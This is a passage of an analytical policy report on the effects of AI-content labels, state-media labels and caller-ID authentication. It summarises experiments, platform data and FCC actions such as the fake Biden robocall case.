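*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, directly tested this effect in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Participants saw twelve posts, mostly about politics, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labelled. Participants rated how likely it was that each event had really happened.

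Labels lowered the rating of an AI image by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing labels also raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 1.9 points (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the direct effect. This increase was clearest for real photographs, at 2.4 points. For unlabelled AI images it was 1.1 points and not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differ. If they do, part of the effect is welcome, since people should trust genuine photographs.

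These estimates can be used to work out roughly when the side effect would outweigh the benefit. Suppose 100 misleading AI images circulate and platforms label half of them. The labelled ones lose 450 points of belief in total and the unlabelled ones gain 95, for a net reduction of 355. If each misleading photograph also gains 1.9 points, about 190 of them would cancel the reduction. Labels could therefore increase belief in misleading images overall if misleading photographs were at least twice as common as misleading AI images. The German experiment did not test whether misleading photographs gain belief in this way, because all its photographs were genuine.

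Other tests have had mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, perhaps because people do not treat headlines as evidence in the way they treat pictures. *It Works When It Works*, a study of political images, found almost no overall effect. It suggests that labelled images made later unlabelled AI images seem authentic but also reminded people that fakes exist, and that these two influences roughly cancelled out.

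The balance between these influences may depend on how many fakes people think a platform misses. Readers have much more reason to trust unlabelled images if they believe the platform catches every fake than if they know that many senders do not comply. A government that advertises its labelling law as comprehensive could therefore make the side effect worse.

### The cost of admitting to AI use

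Labels can also damage the reputation of the people who use them. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found across 13 experiments that people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to Verdict. The tasks included writing messages, analysing data and making art, and the people disclosing included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

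Schilke and Reimann found that rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust, nor did making sure that people already knew about the AI use. Disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory, which is a problem for labelling laws because senders may lose trust even when they are only obeying the law. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. According to Schilke and Reimann, disclosure makes the use of AI seem less legitimate, meaning less in line with what people consider proper for the job.

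Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. In the University of Arizona's summary of the research, *Being honest about using AI*, the two researchers say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will shrink as AI becomes more common and reliable.

People can also penalise a sender that has not used AI. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter was nearly the same in both groups. But many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and those who believed this about the picture they saw were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the picture was real. Labels modestly reduced this difference. The researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, so people who already disliked the outlet may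 have been more likely to suspect it of using AI.

### What an agency risks by disclosing or concealing AI use

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested AI disclosure on posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four CDC posts about melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts. One group saw a notice that AI had generated the posts, another that AI had edited them, and a third that nobody had used AI. A fourth group saw no notice. A fifth also saw no notice, but then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

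The notices that AI had generated or edited the posts lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The CDC's own trustworthiness fell by only 0.01 points, although the margin of error allows for a drop of up to about 0.17. When people learned of the AI use afterwards, the CDC's trustworthiness fell by 0.51 points, and they rated the agency as less transparent than people who had seen a notice from the start did.

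People also learned slightly less from posts with an AI notice. Long and colleagues describe this as 17 percent less information, but that seems to be the fall in the odds of answering a question correctly. Participants got about 79 percent of the questions right on average, so a 17 percent fall in the odds would lower their score by roughly 3 percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight. An agency might still care about a loss of that size in a campaign that reaches millions.

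People found posts labelled "edited" less credible than those labelled "generated", though the difference was not significant. Denying that AI had been used also brought no significant benefit over saying nothing, so human-made posts may not need their own label yet.

*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) found a different pattern, in which people thought less of a writer who had supposedly used AI but did not think less of the writing. The CDC's existing reputation may have protected it, whereas readers knew nothing else about the writer.

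An agency that uses AI therefore has to choose between a small, certain loss of trust in each message if it discloses this and a larger loss of trust in the agency itself if it conceals it and is exposed. If it valued a point on either scale equally, concealment would be the worse choice once the chance of exposure exceeded about 37 percent. A sensible agency would disclose at a lower risk, because disclosure affects trust in one post, while exposure could affect trust in everything the agency publishes, including the next outbreak warning. Agencies are also easier to expose than most senders, since journalists can request their records and auditors can inspect their contracts.

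But the participants who learned of the AI use afterwards also learned that the CDC had chosen to hide it. The experiment does not show how they would have reacted if they had learned only that the agency had used AI and never thought to mention it. They also all heard the news minutes after reading the posts, whereas most real readers would never hear it or would hear it after they had forgotten the post.

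Complying with the law may not protect an agency from this kind of damage. The REAL Act would let officials publish AI-drafted text without a label if staff had reviewed it. A newspaper could still report that the agency had been using AI without telling anyone, and the exemption might not reassure readers. An agency could publish a general statement about its use of AI in advance, but nobody has tested whether the public would count that as disclosure.

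### When a warning does not undo an impression

People can notice and believe an accurate label and still be influenced by what they then see. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, published in *Communications Psychology*, describes three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake video in which someone seemed to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Some first read a warning that it was fake. All then answered questions about whether the person was guilty.

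*Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement*, a summary by the security firm Red Sky Alliance, reports that most participants relied on the content of a deepfake video even after an explicit warning that it was fake, and that this included people who said they believed the warning. If so, better detectors and more visible labels would not solve the problem, because these viewers already knew what a label could tell them.

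The result may have explanations other than viewers being unable to forget the confession. Viewers asked about a stranger's guilt have little to go on except the video, and may assume that the question has an answer. They might also reason, poorly, that anyone worth framing has probably done something.

PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a week-long experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In the experiment, deepfakes damaged real politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised that the videos were fake.

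Labelling laws mostly treat a labelled deepfake as acceptable. But if the White House had labelled its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, some viewers would probably still have remembered her as sobbing during her arrest. A rule against making the fake, such as the British policy on changing the meaning of existing material, protects the person in the picture better than a rule about labelling it.

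### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

Readers tend to take "AI-generated" as a warning, so a label could instead state the potential harm directly. *Labeling AI-generated media online*, by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. The first experiment tested labels adapted from those that platforms were using or might use. The second varied separately whether a label said AI had generated the image and whether it said the image could mislead people.

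The table shows how much different labels reduced belief in these experiments and in the German one. The figures marked "about" are calculated from averages that Wittenberg and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Wording of the label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| | "False" | −0.23 |
| | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
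| Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | "AI-generated" | about −0.23 |
| | "Misleading" | about −0.21 |
| | Both | −0.34 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "AI-generated" | −0.27 |
| | "Misleading", with a note that AI made the image | −0.28 |

The word "manipulated" reduced belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did, but "misleading" did not. A label that combined the two statements had the largest effect, though it was somewhat smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In Germany, Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between their two labels, but both mentioned AI, so this was a weak test of the wording.

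Wording seems to matter more for whether people share a post. In the first American experiment, the "AI-generated" label hardly changed people's willingness to share the post, while each of the other three labels reduced it. In the second experiment, the effects on sharing were smaller and less certain. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels made people less willing to share headlines, so the weak effect of the "AI-generated" label in the first experiment may not extend to text. All these studies measured what people said they would share rather than what they actually shared.

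More detailed labels have not worked much better. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that its 105 participants considered more detailed labels on AI images more transparent but engaged with the posts just as much. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an experiment on news articles with only 40 participants, one-line and detailed disclosures both led people to check sources more, but only the detailed ones reduced trust. If larger studies confirm this, a short notice may be the better choice for an honest publisher.

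Explaining why the sender used AI might help. A study by Li and Lu, which *Unspectacular Feed* summarises, found that people responded better to an AI-generated news image if the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than if it said it was saving money. They still trusted the publisher less than when it used a photograph. Such an explanation is close to intent disclosure, but it gives the reason for using AI rather than the aim of the message.

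Larger labels are another option. In The Dais' *Human or AI*, a Canadian survey experiment with a mock Facebook feed, small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, and full-screen labels worked best. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants also said they had missed the small banner at first. But a federal judge objected to California's deepfake law partly because of the label's size, so an American legislature may not be able to require the most effective design.

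Harm labels such as "may mislead" also require someone to judge the claim, whereas software can add "AI-generated" to any file in which it finds a watermark. All the images in the American experiments were misleading, so the results do not show how a mistaken harm label would affect belief in a true post. A government with the power to assign harm labels could put them on accurate criticism of itself, and these experiments suggest that readers would then believe the criticism less.

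## Studies of naming a government as the source

In experiments on Russian material, Americans who learned the source were less willing to "like" a post, but news coverage still changed their opinions. These results only partly support the idea that naming a government makes readers resist its message more by revealing a motive.

### Russian articles and memes

RT, formerly Russia Today, is an international broadcaster that the Russian government founded in 2005 and finances. Carter and Carter (2021), in *Questioning More*, tested whether its coverage influences Americans. Exposure to RT made them 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to support the United States giving up its role as a cooperative world leader. The effect appeared among supporters of both parties. It persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT, though disclosure may have reduced it slightly.

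In *Demonizing the enemy*, Fisher (2020) gave Americans an RT article about human rights violations in Ukraine. He varied whether they knew the article came from a Russian-funded network and whether they read about the network's intentions. The article lowered people's opinion of Ukraine whether or not they knew the source. Learning the network's intentions seemed to protect politically aware readers somewhat, but readers who knew little about Ukraine became even more critical of the country.

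Fisher's result conflicts with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, in which revealing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Their participants could argue back about familiar kinds of policy, but someone who knows nothing about Ukraine has little basis for doing so. Carter and Carter found that RT had no effect on Americans' views of domestic politics, which also suggests that foreign propaganda works best on subjects people know little about.

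The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial with more than 1,500 Facebook users to test memes that Russia had used in 2016. Some participants learned where the memes came from, and others watched a video on media literacy. RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits Its Mark* (2020) reports that partisans on the left and right reacted strongly to the memes, but that people were less likely to "like" a post when they learned it was part of a foreign campaign.

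This result may differ from the RT results because RAND measured a different response. Friends can see a "like", so people may withhold it out of embarrassment even if they agree with the post. The memes had also circulated under false American identities, so naming Russia exposed a deception. Telling readers who funds RT only adds a fact about a news outlet, and they may still think its reporting is accurate. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

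### YouTube's funding notices

In February 2018, YouTube began placing notices under videos from broadcasters with government or public funding. *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) reports two online experiments on the notice for RT's videos, with 580 Americans in April 2020 and 1,275 in July. Participants watched either an unrelated video about birdwatching or an RT video. The RT video had no notice, YouTube's own notice, or the same words shown for ten seconds before and after it.

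YouTube changed its notice from grey to blue between the experiments. The table shows how many people noticed each version and how many then knew that RT was state-funded.

| Experiment and notice | Noticed a label | Knew RT was state-funded |
|---|---|---|
| April, YouTube's grey notice | 38% | 36% |
| April, notice inside the video | 75% | about 48% |
| July, YouTube's blue notice | 51% | 51% |
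| July, notice inside the video | 71% | 64% |

The grey notice did not increase knowledge of RT's funding. The blue one increased it by 10 points, but half of the people who saw it still did not know who paid for the channel.

The July video accused American news organisations of inventing stories about Russian interference. Without a notice, it reduced trust in outlets such as CNN and NBC by about 5 percent compared with the birdwatching video. With YouTube's notice, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant, and with the notice inside the video, there was no detectable drop. These results suggest that notices may help, but a significant drop in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the groups differ. Viewers who saw YouTube's notice also watched on the real site, surrounded by recommended videos, while the others watched inside the survey.

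The notice also had a side effect. People who saw YouTube's version said they would put less trust in news from social media and from outlets they didn't often come across. That might protect them from other propaganda channels, but it could also hurt small, honest newspapers.

*Look Who's Watching* (Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini, 2021) analysed 8,071 comments that viewers left on 88 videos from five state-funded channels. The videos were uploaded in the three days before and after YouTube introduced the notices. RT's videos received fewer likes afterwards, but comments on them were 30 percent less likely to be critical and 70 percent less likely to criticise RT as a source. Perhaps critics thought the notice made their comments unnecessary, or they stopped watching. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the study covers only a few days of news and people could keep commenting on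 the earlier videos after the notices arrived.

### Labels that hardly anyone noticed

Twitter, now called X, began labelling accounts "state-affiliated media" in August 2020, in small grey text under the account's name. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2022 experiment that copied this design with 2,555 Americans. Participants judged 16 tweets, including three true and three false tweets attributed to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that few of them had heard of. Depending on their group, they saw the newspaper tagged as Chinese state-affiliated media, Serbian state-affiliated media, or just state-affiliated media. Another group saw fact-check labels on the false tweets, and a control group saw no labels.

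On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the accuracy of the false tweets from Global Times at 1.92 without a tag and 1.96 with one. The 95 percent interval for the tag's effect runs from −0.03 to +0.09 points, so a useful reduction is very unlikely. The tag did not reduce trust in Global Times either. The fact-check label lowered the accuracy rating to 1.73, even though people already doubted the false tweets, which left little room for improvement.

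Only 15 to 31 percent of people in the tagged groups correctly recalled the tag, compared with 52 percent for the fact-check label. The fact-check label was larger, blue and directly below the tweet. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the design of Twitter's tag than against naming governments in general.

Some people may also have misunderstood the tag. A third of participants said they had at least moderate confidence in state-affiliated media, and a tag naming China or Serbia made these people rate the false tweets as more accurate, by about 0.12 points. Betzer and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs replication.

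*Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, which combines two randomised experiments with data from Facebook, found that "state-controlled media" labels reduced engagement when people noticed them and disliked the country named. Training made more people notice the labels. Naming a country that people like, such as Canada, may increase engagement. Labels that name the source therefore help readers apply their existing opinion of that government to a message, whether or not that opinion fits the message.

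A label can instead describe how a post tries to persuade. In *What's in a Label?* (2025), Jose, Geeng and colleagues added notices to posts that used propaganda techniques, such as fallacious reasoning or appeals to emotion. The 1,187 participants were 2.4 times less likely to say they would share the posts with notices. Such labels do not depend on a government's reputation, but someone has to judge each post.

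### Separating the label from the algorithm

People shared fewer tweets from Chinese state media after Twitter introduced its labels. The China Media Project, a research group, compared engagement with 33 accounts in the 50 days before and after the change. The three largest, CGTN, Xinhua and the People's Daily, got over 20 percent fewer likes and shares per tweet. *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2023) analysed 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese accounts and found that sharing fell immediately and stayed lower, especially for political content.

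However, Twitter also stopped recommending these accounts when it labelled them, which may also have reduced sharing. "It seems Twitter will eventually choke my account," wrote Hu Xijin, then the editor of Global Times. The larger fall in sharing of political tweets suggests that the label itself had some effect, since Twitter restricted recommendations of a labelled account's tweets whatever their subject. An account devoted to pandas gained more than 50 percent in both likes and retweets. But political tweets may also have depended more on recommendations to reach new readers.

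Twitter reversed the two policies about three weeks apart in 2023, which makes it easier to tell their effects apart.

| Period | Label on state media accounts | Twitter recommends the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6 August 2020 | No | Yes |
| August 2020 to late March 2023 | Yes | No |
| About 29 March to 20 April 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| From 21 April 2023 | No | Yes |

DFRLab's *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023), which analysed accounts run by Russia's RT, China's CGTN and Iran's PressTV, estimates the March date. Several accounts that had been losing followers for months suddenly began to gain them, including RT's Arabic account, which had more than five million followers. All of them still carried their labels, so removing the labels cannot explain the change. Some other accounts kept losing followers, so being recommended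 again did not help every account.

NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) compared engagement with 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts before and after Twitter removed their labels. Likes and reposts rose 70 percent, from 2.93 million in the 90 days before to 4.98 million in the 90 days after, according to The Hill's *Russia, China, Iran state media see boost on X*. The increase does not measure the effect of the labels alone, because Twitter had not been recommending the accounts for most of the earlier period.

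Comparing the three weeks before 21 April with the weeks after it would come closer to isolating the label's effect. But DW's *Twitter removes 'government-funded' media labels* (2023) reported that Twitter was removing blue verification ticks from accounts that did not pay for them at almost the same time, and readers might have responded to either change. The field data therefore show that labelling and reduced recommendation together probably cut the reach of state media, but not how much a law requiring only a label would reduce it.

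### Who counts as state media

Platforms have used two tests to decide which outlets to label. YouTube's test was government funding, which is easy to check but puts the BBC and the American broadcaster PBS in the same category as RT. Voice of America and Al Jazeera objected to being treated like propaganda outlets. Facebook and Twitter originally asked whether a government controlled the editorial content. Editorial control is closer to what a reader needs to know, but assessing it requires judgment. Facebook exempted the BBC, as infoDOCKET noted, and Twitter exempted the BBC and NPR, the American public radio network.

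In April 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, Twitter labelled NPR "state-affiliated media". It later changed the wording to "government-funded media" and applied that label to the BBC too. NPR receives only a small part of its money from the federal government, and households finance most of the BBC through a licence fee. The BBC objected, and Twitter changed the BBC's label to "publicly funded". NPR and PBS stopped using the platform. On 21 April Twitter removed all such labels, including the least controversial ones, such as those on RT and Xinhua.

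The editorial test also has hard cases. Every Chinese news outlet must have an official sponsoring institution, so "state-affiliated" is literally true of Caixin, a commercial magazine. But Caixin questioned the official Covid-19 death toll in Wuhan and publicly criticised a censor's order to delete one of its articles. Fang Kecheng, a journalism professor in Hong Kong, suggested to the China Media Project that labels could link to a detailed description of each outlet. That would be more accurate, though few readers would probably follow the link. (American law on foreign agents asks whom a person is working for, which avoids having to classify whole news organisations.)

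Platforms can miss most of the relevant accounts even when the definition is clear. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that Twitter had labelled only 14 percent of Chinese diplomats' accounts as government-affiliated.

A label on an account is also easily lost when someone else republishes its content, because readers of the copy may not see the original page. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) found RT articles on other websites aimed at readers from Iraq to New Zealand, often with no sign of where they came from. In EU search results, where RT was effectively blocked, the Alliance found more than 3,000 links to identical or nearly identical copies on 316 domains.

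### Revealing where an account operates

In November 2025, X began showing each account's country or region on its profile, which it infers mainly from internet addresses. The display does not name a government, but it can expose a foreign account that poses as American. Unlike a label written by the sender, it doesn't rely on the sender's honesty, although a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, can make the location wrong.

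In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and mentioned US politics in their profiles. X's location display contradicted the claimed location of half of them. The researchers compared how much each group's posting changed from the seven weeks before the display appeared to the fourteen weeks after. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a busy week of news, would cancel out.

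The contradicted accounts posted 13.1 percent less than they would have had they followed the same trend as the others. The fall was 29 percent for accounts that X placed in Africa, 24 percent for those in Asia, and close to zero for those in Europe. Some of the European accounts may belong to Americans who have moved there and have nothing to hide. Replies to people in the United States fell by 10 percent, while replies to people elsewhere did not change significantly.

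Readers hardly reacted. Reposts and replies per post fell by an estimated 1.2 percent, with an interval from a 6.7 percent fall to a 4.6 percent rise. Many readers probably never saw the location, because X shows it on the profile page instead of beside each post, but the senders knew that anyone could look it up.

This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can deter senders even when it has little effect on readers. But operators may have abandoned exposed accounts and opened new ones, which a study of existing accounts would miss. The exposed accounts also resembled fraudsters' accounts at least as much as government agents' accounts. Before the change, they had posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than accounts with accurate locations had, but no more left-wing or right-wing content. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a well-funded intelligence service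 would give up.

### AI-written propaganda and the missing experiment

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,646 French articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. The articles appeared on 84 websites made to look like news media, some of which imitated real newspapers. The French agency VIGINUM and the security researchers Insikt Group had exposed the operation in 2025.

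The researchers found traces of the instructions or other stray text from a language model on 50 of the websites. One article included a ten-point checklist on which the model had reported its compliance. The instructions included condemning President Macron and Ukraine's leadership, talking about Putin positively and not mentioning other media. Consistent with the instruction not to mention other media, only 11 percent of sentences in the articles contained quotations, compared with 32 percent in ordinary French news articles on similar subjects.

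The checklist accidentally revealed that AI had written the article and what the article was for. A sender label would also have had to name who was behind the operation, which the operators had good reason to withhold. Readers could learn that name only from outside investigators. Icard and colleagues studied the texts, not their readers, so their work does not show whether the articles persuaded anyone or whether a label would have helped.

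No published experiment appears to have tested a government label and an AI label together. Gallegos and colleagues did not attribute their policy messages to a government. Long and colleagues' experiment on the CDC came closer, but no participants saw the same posts without the agency's name, so it cannot show the effect of naming the agency.

A proper test would randomly assign people to see the same message with no label, an AI label, a government label or both. It could show whether the AI label adds anything once readers know that a government is responsible, or whether it distracts them from the government's name. The experiment would have to be large. With four equal groups, detecting that one label changes the effect of the other takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large average effect of one label.

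## Checking who sent a call or text message

A label that names a government as the sender helps readers only if that government sent the message. A fraudster can type a ministry's name at the top of a text as easily as the ministry can, and for decades callers could make almost any number appear on the recipient's phone. American carriers have had to check callers' numbers since June 2021, and their experience since then shows how dishonest senders respond when a law requires such a check.

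Callers can have legitimate reasons to display a number other than their own. A doctor who calls a patient from a mobile phone may want to show the clinic's number, and many businesses show their main line on every outgoing call. The law therefore can't ban the practice outright, and the carrier has to check whether the caller has a right to use the number.

### How a carrier signs a call

The American system, STIR/SHAKEN, takes its name from two sets of technical standards. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal by the telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes how it works. The caller's carrier chooses one of three attestation levels, based on how much it knows about the customer and the number. It puts this level, the caller's number and its own name into a small digital token, which it signs with a private cryptographic key. The token also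 contains the recipient's number and the time, which makes it hard to reuse for another call.

The token travels with the call through any carriers in between. The recipient's carrier looks up the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the number on the way. The carrier can then connect the call, block it or add a warning such as "Scam Likely". In deciding, it considers the attestation level and other signs, such as a sudden burst of calls from one number.

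To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved companies, and an industry body can withdraw its right to have one. The signature is therefore good evidence of which carrier signed the call. It is evidence about the caller only if that carrier did its own checks properly, and the three levels are supposed to indicate how much it checked:

- **A, full attestation.** The carrier put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer is entitled to use the number.
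- **B, partial attestation.** The carrier put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the customer's link to the number.
- **C, gateway attestation.** The carrier has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad, or cannot meet the conditions for the other levels.

A carrier that gives a call an A is claiming to know that nobody has spoofed the number. It is not vouching for the name on the recipient's screen, the speaker's identity, or anything the caller says, nor is it claiming that the voice is human. If the customer is a company that makes calls for others, even a correct A does not identify the client.

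### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls played voters a message in an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although people who voted in the primary could still vote in November. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traced the calls to the political consultant Steve Kramer. He had hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the services of Life Corporation. Life sent 3,978 of the calls through the carrier Lingo Telecom.

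Recipients saw a phone number that belonged to the spouse of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The former chair was treasurer of a group urging people to write in Biden's name in the primary, so a voter who looked up the number would have found a plausible source. Neither the former chair nor the spouse knew about the calls.

Lingo gave its customer's calls an A-level attestation. It relied on the customer's assurance that it was entitled to the numbers it used, without checking. The cryptography worked, since Lingo had signed the calls and nobody needed to alter the number afterwards. Other carriers therefore received Lingo's false claim intact, which made them less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

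The recording was cheap to make. One FCC commissioner said that it had taken an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150.

American rules already required callers who use a recorded or artificial voice to identify themselves at the start of the message, as the FCC noted in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The fake Biden message did not name Kramer, and the technical check, which was also compulsory, did not show voters who was calling.

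### Who paid for it

The FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million and settled for $1 million. Under the settlement, according to Telecompetitor, Lingo may give A-level attestation only to calls from numbers it supplied itself, and must check its customers' identities against independent records. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a law against misleading caller ID, which applies whether the voice is AI-generated or human.

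New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025 (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). That November, a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters after he failed to appear. He said he would not pay, and he had also refused to pay the FCC's fine (Insurance Journal, 2025).

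Regulators had more success with the carrier than with the sender. Lingo needs other carriers' cooperation to stay in business, so it had good reason to settle and change its practices. A consultant who refuses to pay has less to lose, and an operator in another country may have nothing to lose.

### American rules on AI voices

Eighteen days after the calls, the FCC (2024) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law on robocalls. The FCC announced in a press release that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal, but JD Supra pointed out that the ruling only applied the Act's existing restrictions to them. A company can still use an AI voice if the recipient has agreed to such calls, and the ruling does not require the company to say that the voice is AI-generated.

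In August 2024 the FCC proposed what amounts to an AI-identity label for telephone calls. Callers using an AI-generated voice would have to say so at the start of each call. When asking people for permission to call, they would also have to explain that this might include AI-generated calls. People with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls would be exempt.

The FCC asked for views on whether the notice would be useful, given that callers already have to identify themselves, and whether a special tone or an icon would work better. It does not appear to have adopted the proposal. An accurate notice would have exposed the fake Biden call as AI-generated, so someone making such a call would leave the notice out.

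In 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to loosen the rules by letting political callers use recorded or AI voices on cellphones without consent. It said this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the current rules restrict free speech, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a consumer group's objection that the change could spread imitations of well-known voices. The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

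The dispute over consent also affects how much voters depend on sender information. Under the current rule, a voter who has never agreed to automated calls has some reason to suspect any they receive. If political callers no longer needed consent, the voter would have to judge each call by its number and by how the voice identified itself.

### How often the top level is wrong

TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of carriers that use its products. According to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8 percent of calls were signed when they reached the recipient's carrier. That was the highest share TransNexus had recorded, up from 38.0 percent in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). Many calls arrive unsigned because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, and a call that passes through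 older equipment can lose its signature.

The last column of the table multiplies the two before it.

| Attestation level, August 2026 | Share of all calls received | Share of these that were robocalls | Robocalls per 1,000 calls received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 5.4 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 2.2 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 6.2 |

(The three levels add up to 47.5 percent of calls rather than 54.8 percent, and TransNexus does not explain the difference.)

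A call with an A was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as one with a C, so the level helps distinguish robocalls from other calls. But A is by far the most common level, and about 39 percent of the robocalls in the table had an A. A carrier that blocked every C-level call would miss all of those robocalls and cut off many honest callers from abroad.

Figures on illegal calls are worse. The FCC quotes an estimate from Numeracle, which sells caller verification, that 48 percent of them carry an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Numeracle has a commercial interest in showing that the present system is weak, but the association's figure also suggests that it is.

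Data from TNS, another call-screening company, come closest to a direct test of whether carriers check. TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which should never get an A because no customer can be entitled to use an invalid number. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of these calls, and smaller carriers gave one to 57 percent. In its 2026 report, TNS concluded that an A now gives less assurance that a call is legitimate.

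The problem seems to be concentrated in a few companies. Another firm, ZipDX, traced 90 percent of the problematic calls it analysed to 45 carriers, while the FCC's database of voice providers had 10,872 entries in April 2026. In August, the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed, down from 89.4 percent in September 2025. TransNexus advises other carriers to consider the reputation of the company that signed a call as well as the level it chose, which makes sense because the signature reliably identifies the carrier even when the carrier's claim about the caller is worthless.

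### Making carriers check

Some wrong attestations are not deliberate. A business may get its number from one company and place its calls through another, which has no record of who holds the number. A caller may also go through a reseller, so the carrier that signs the call knows only the reseller. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to specify what evidence a carrier needs before it can give an A, and to make the company that deals directly with the caller choose the level. Carriers would also have to investigate the companies whose calls they accept, including who owns those companies.

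The FCC has also begun removing carriers altogether. In September, it ordered American networks to block all traffic from 14 providers within two days (FCC, 2026). In November, it voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications companies from getting US phone numbers directly (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Internet-calling companies will also need new security certifications to get direct access to numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Operators may come back under a new company name, but each return takes time and money.

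Stricter checks on callers raise the anonymity problem again. Another FCC proposal would make phone companies collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second phone number. The public would not see these details, as with the tiered social media accounts that Khachaturov and colleagues propose. Bode (2026) reported in *shaken/stir* that 16 groups had objected on privacy grounds. Someone hiding from a violent partner, or a source who wants to call a journalist, may have good reason to use a phone that no company can connect to them.

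A separate FCC proposal from October 2025 would be more useful to recipients. Many phones show a tick or the word "verified" for a call with an A, which people can easily mistake for approval of the caller. The proposal would require carriers that pass on such a sign to also send the caller's verified name. According to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*, it would also reconsider an older rule that recorded messages must give a phone number, so it might weaken that requirement.

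### Registers of text message senders

STIR/SHAKEN covers calls but not texts. In many countries, a company that sends texts in bulk can replace its number with a short name, such as a bank's. For years it could use almost any name. Phones group messages by sender name, so a forged text could appear directly below the bank's real ones.

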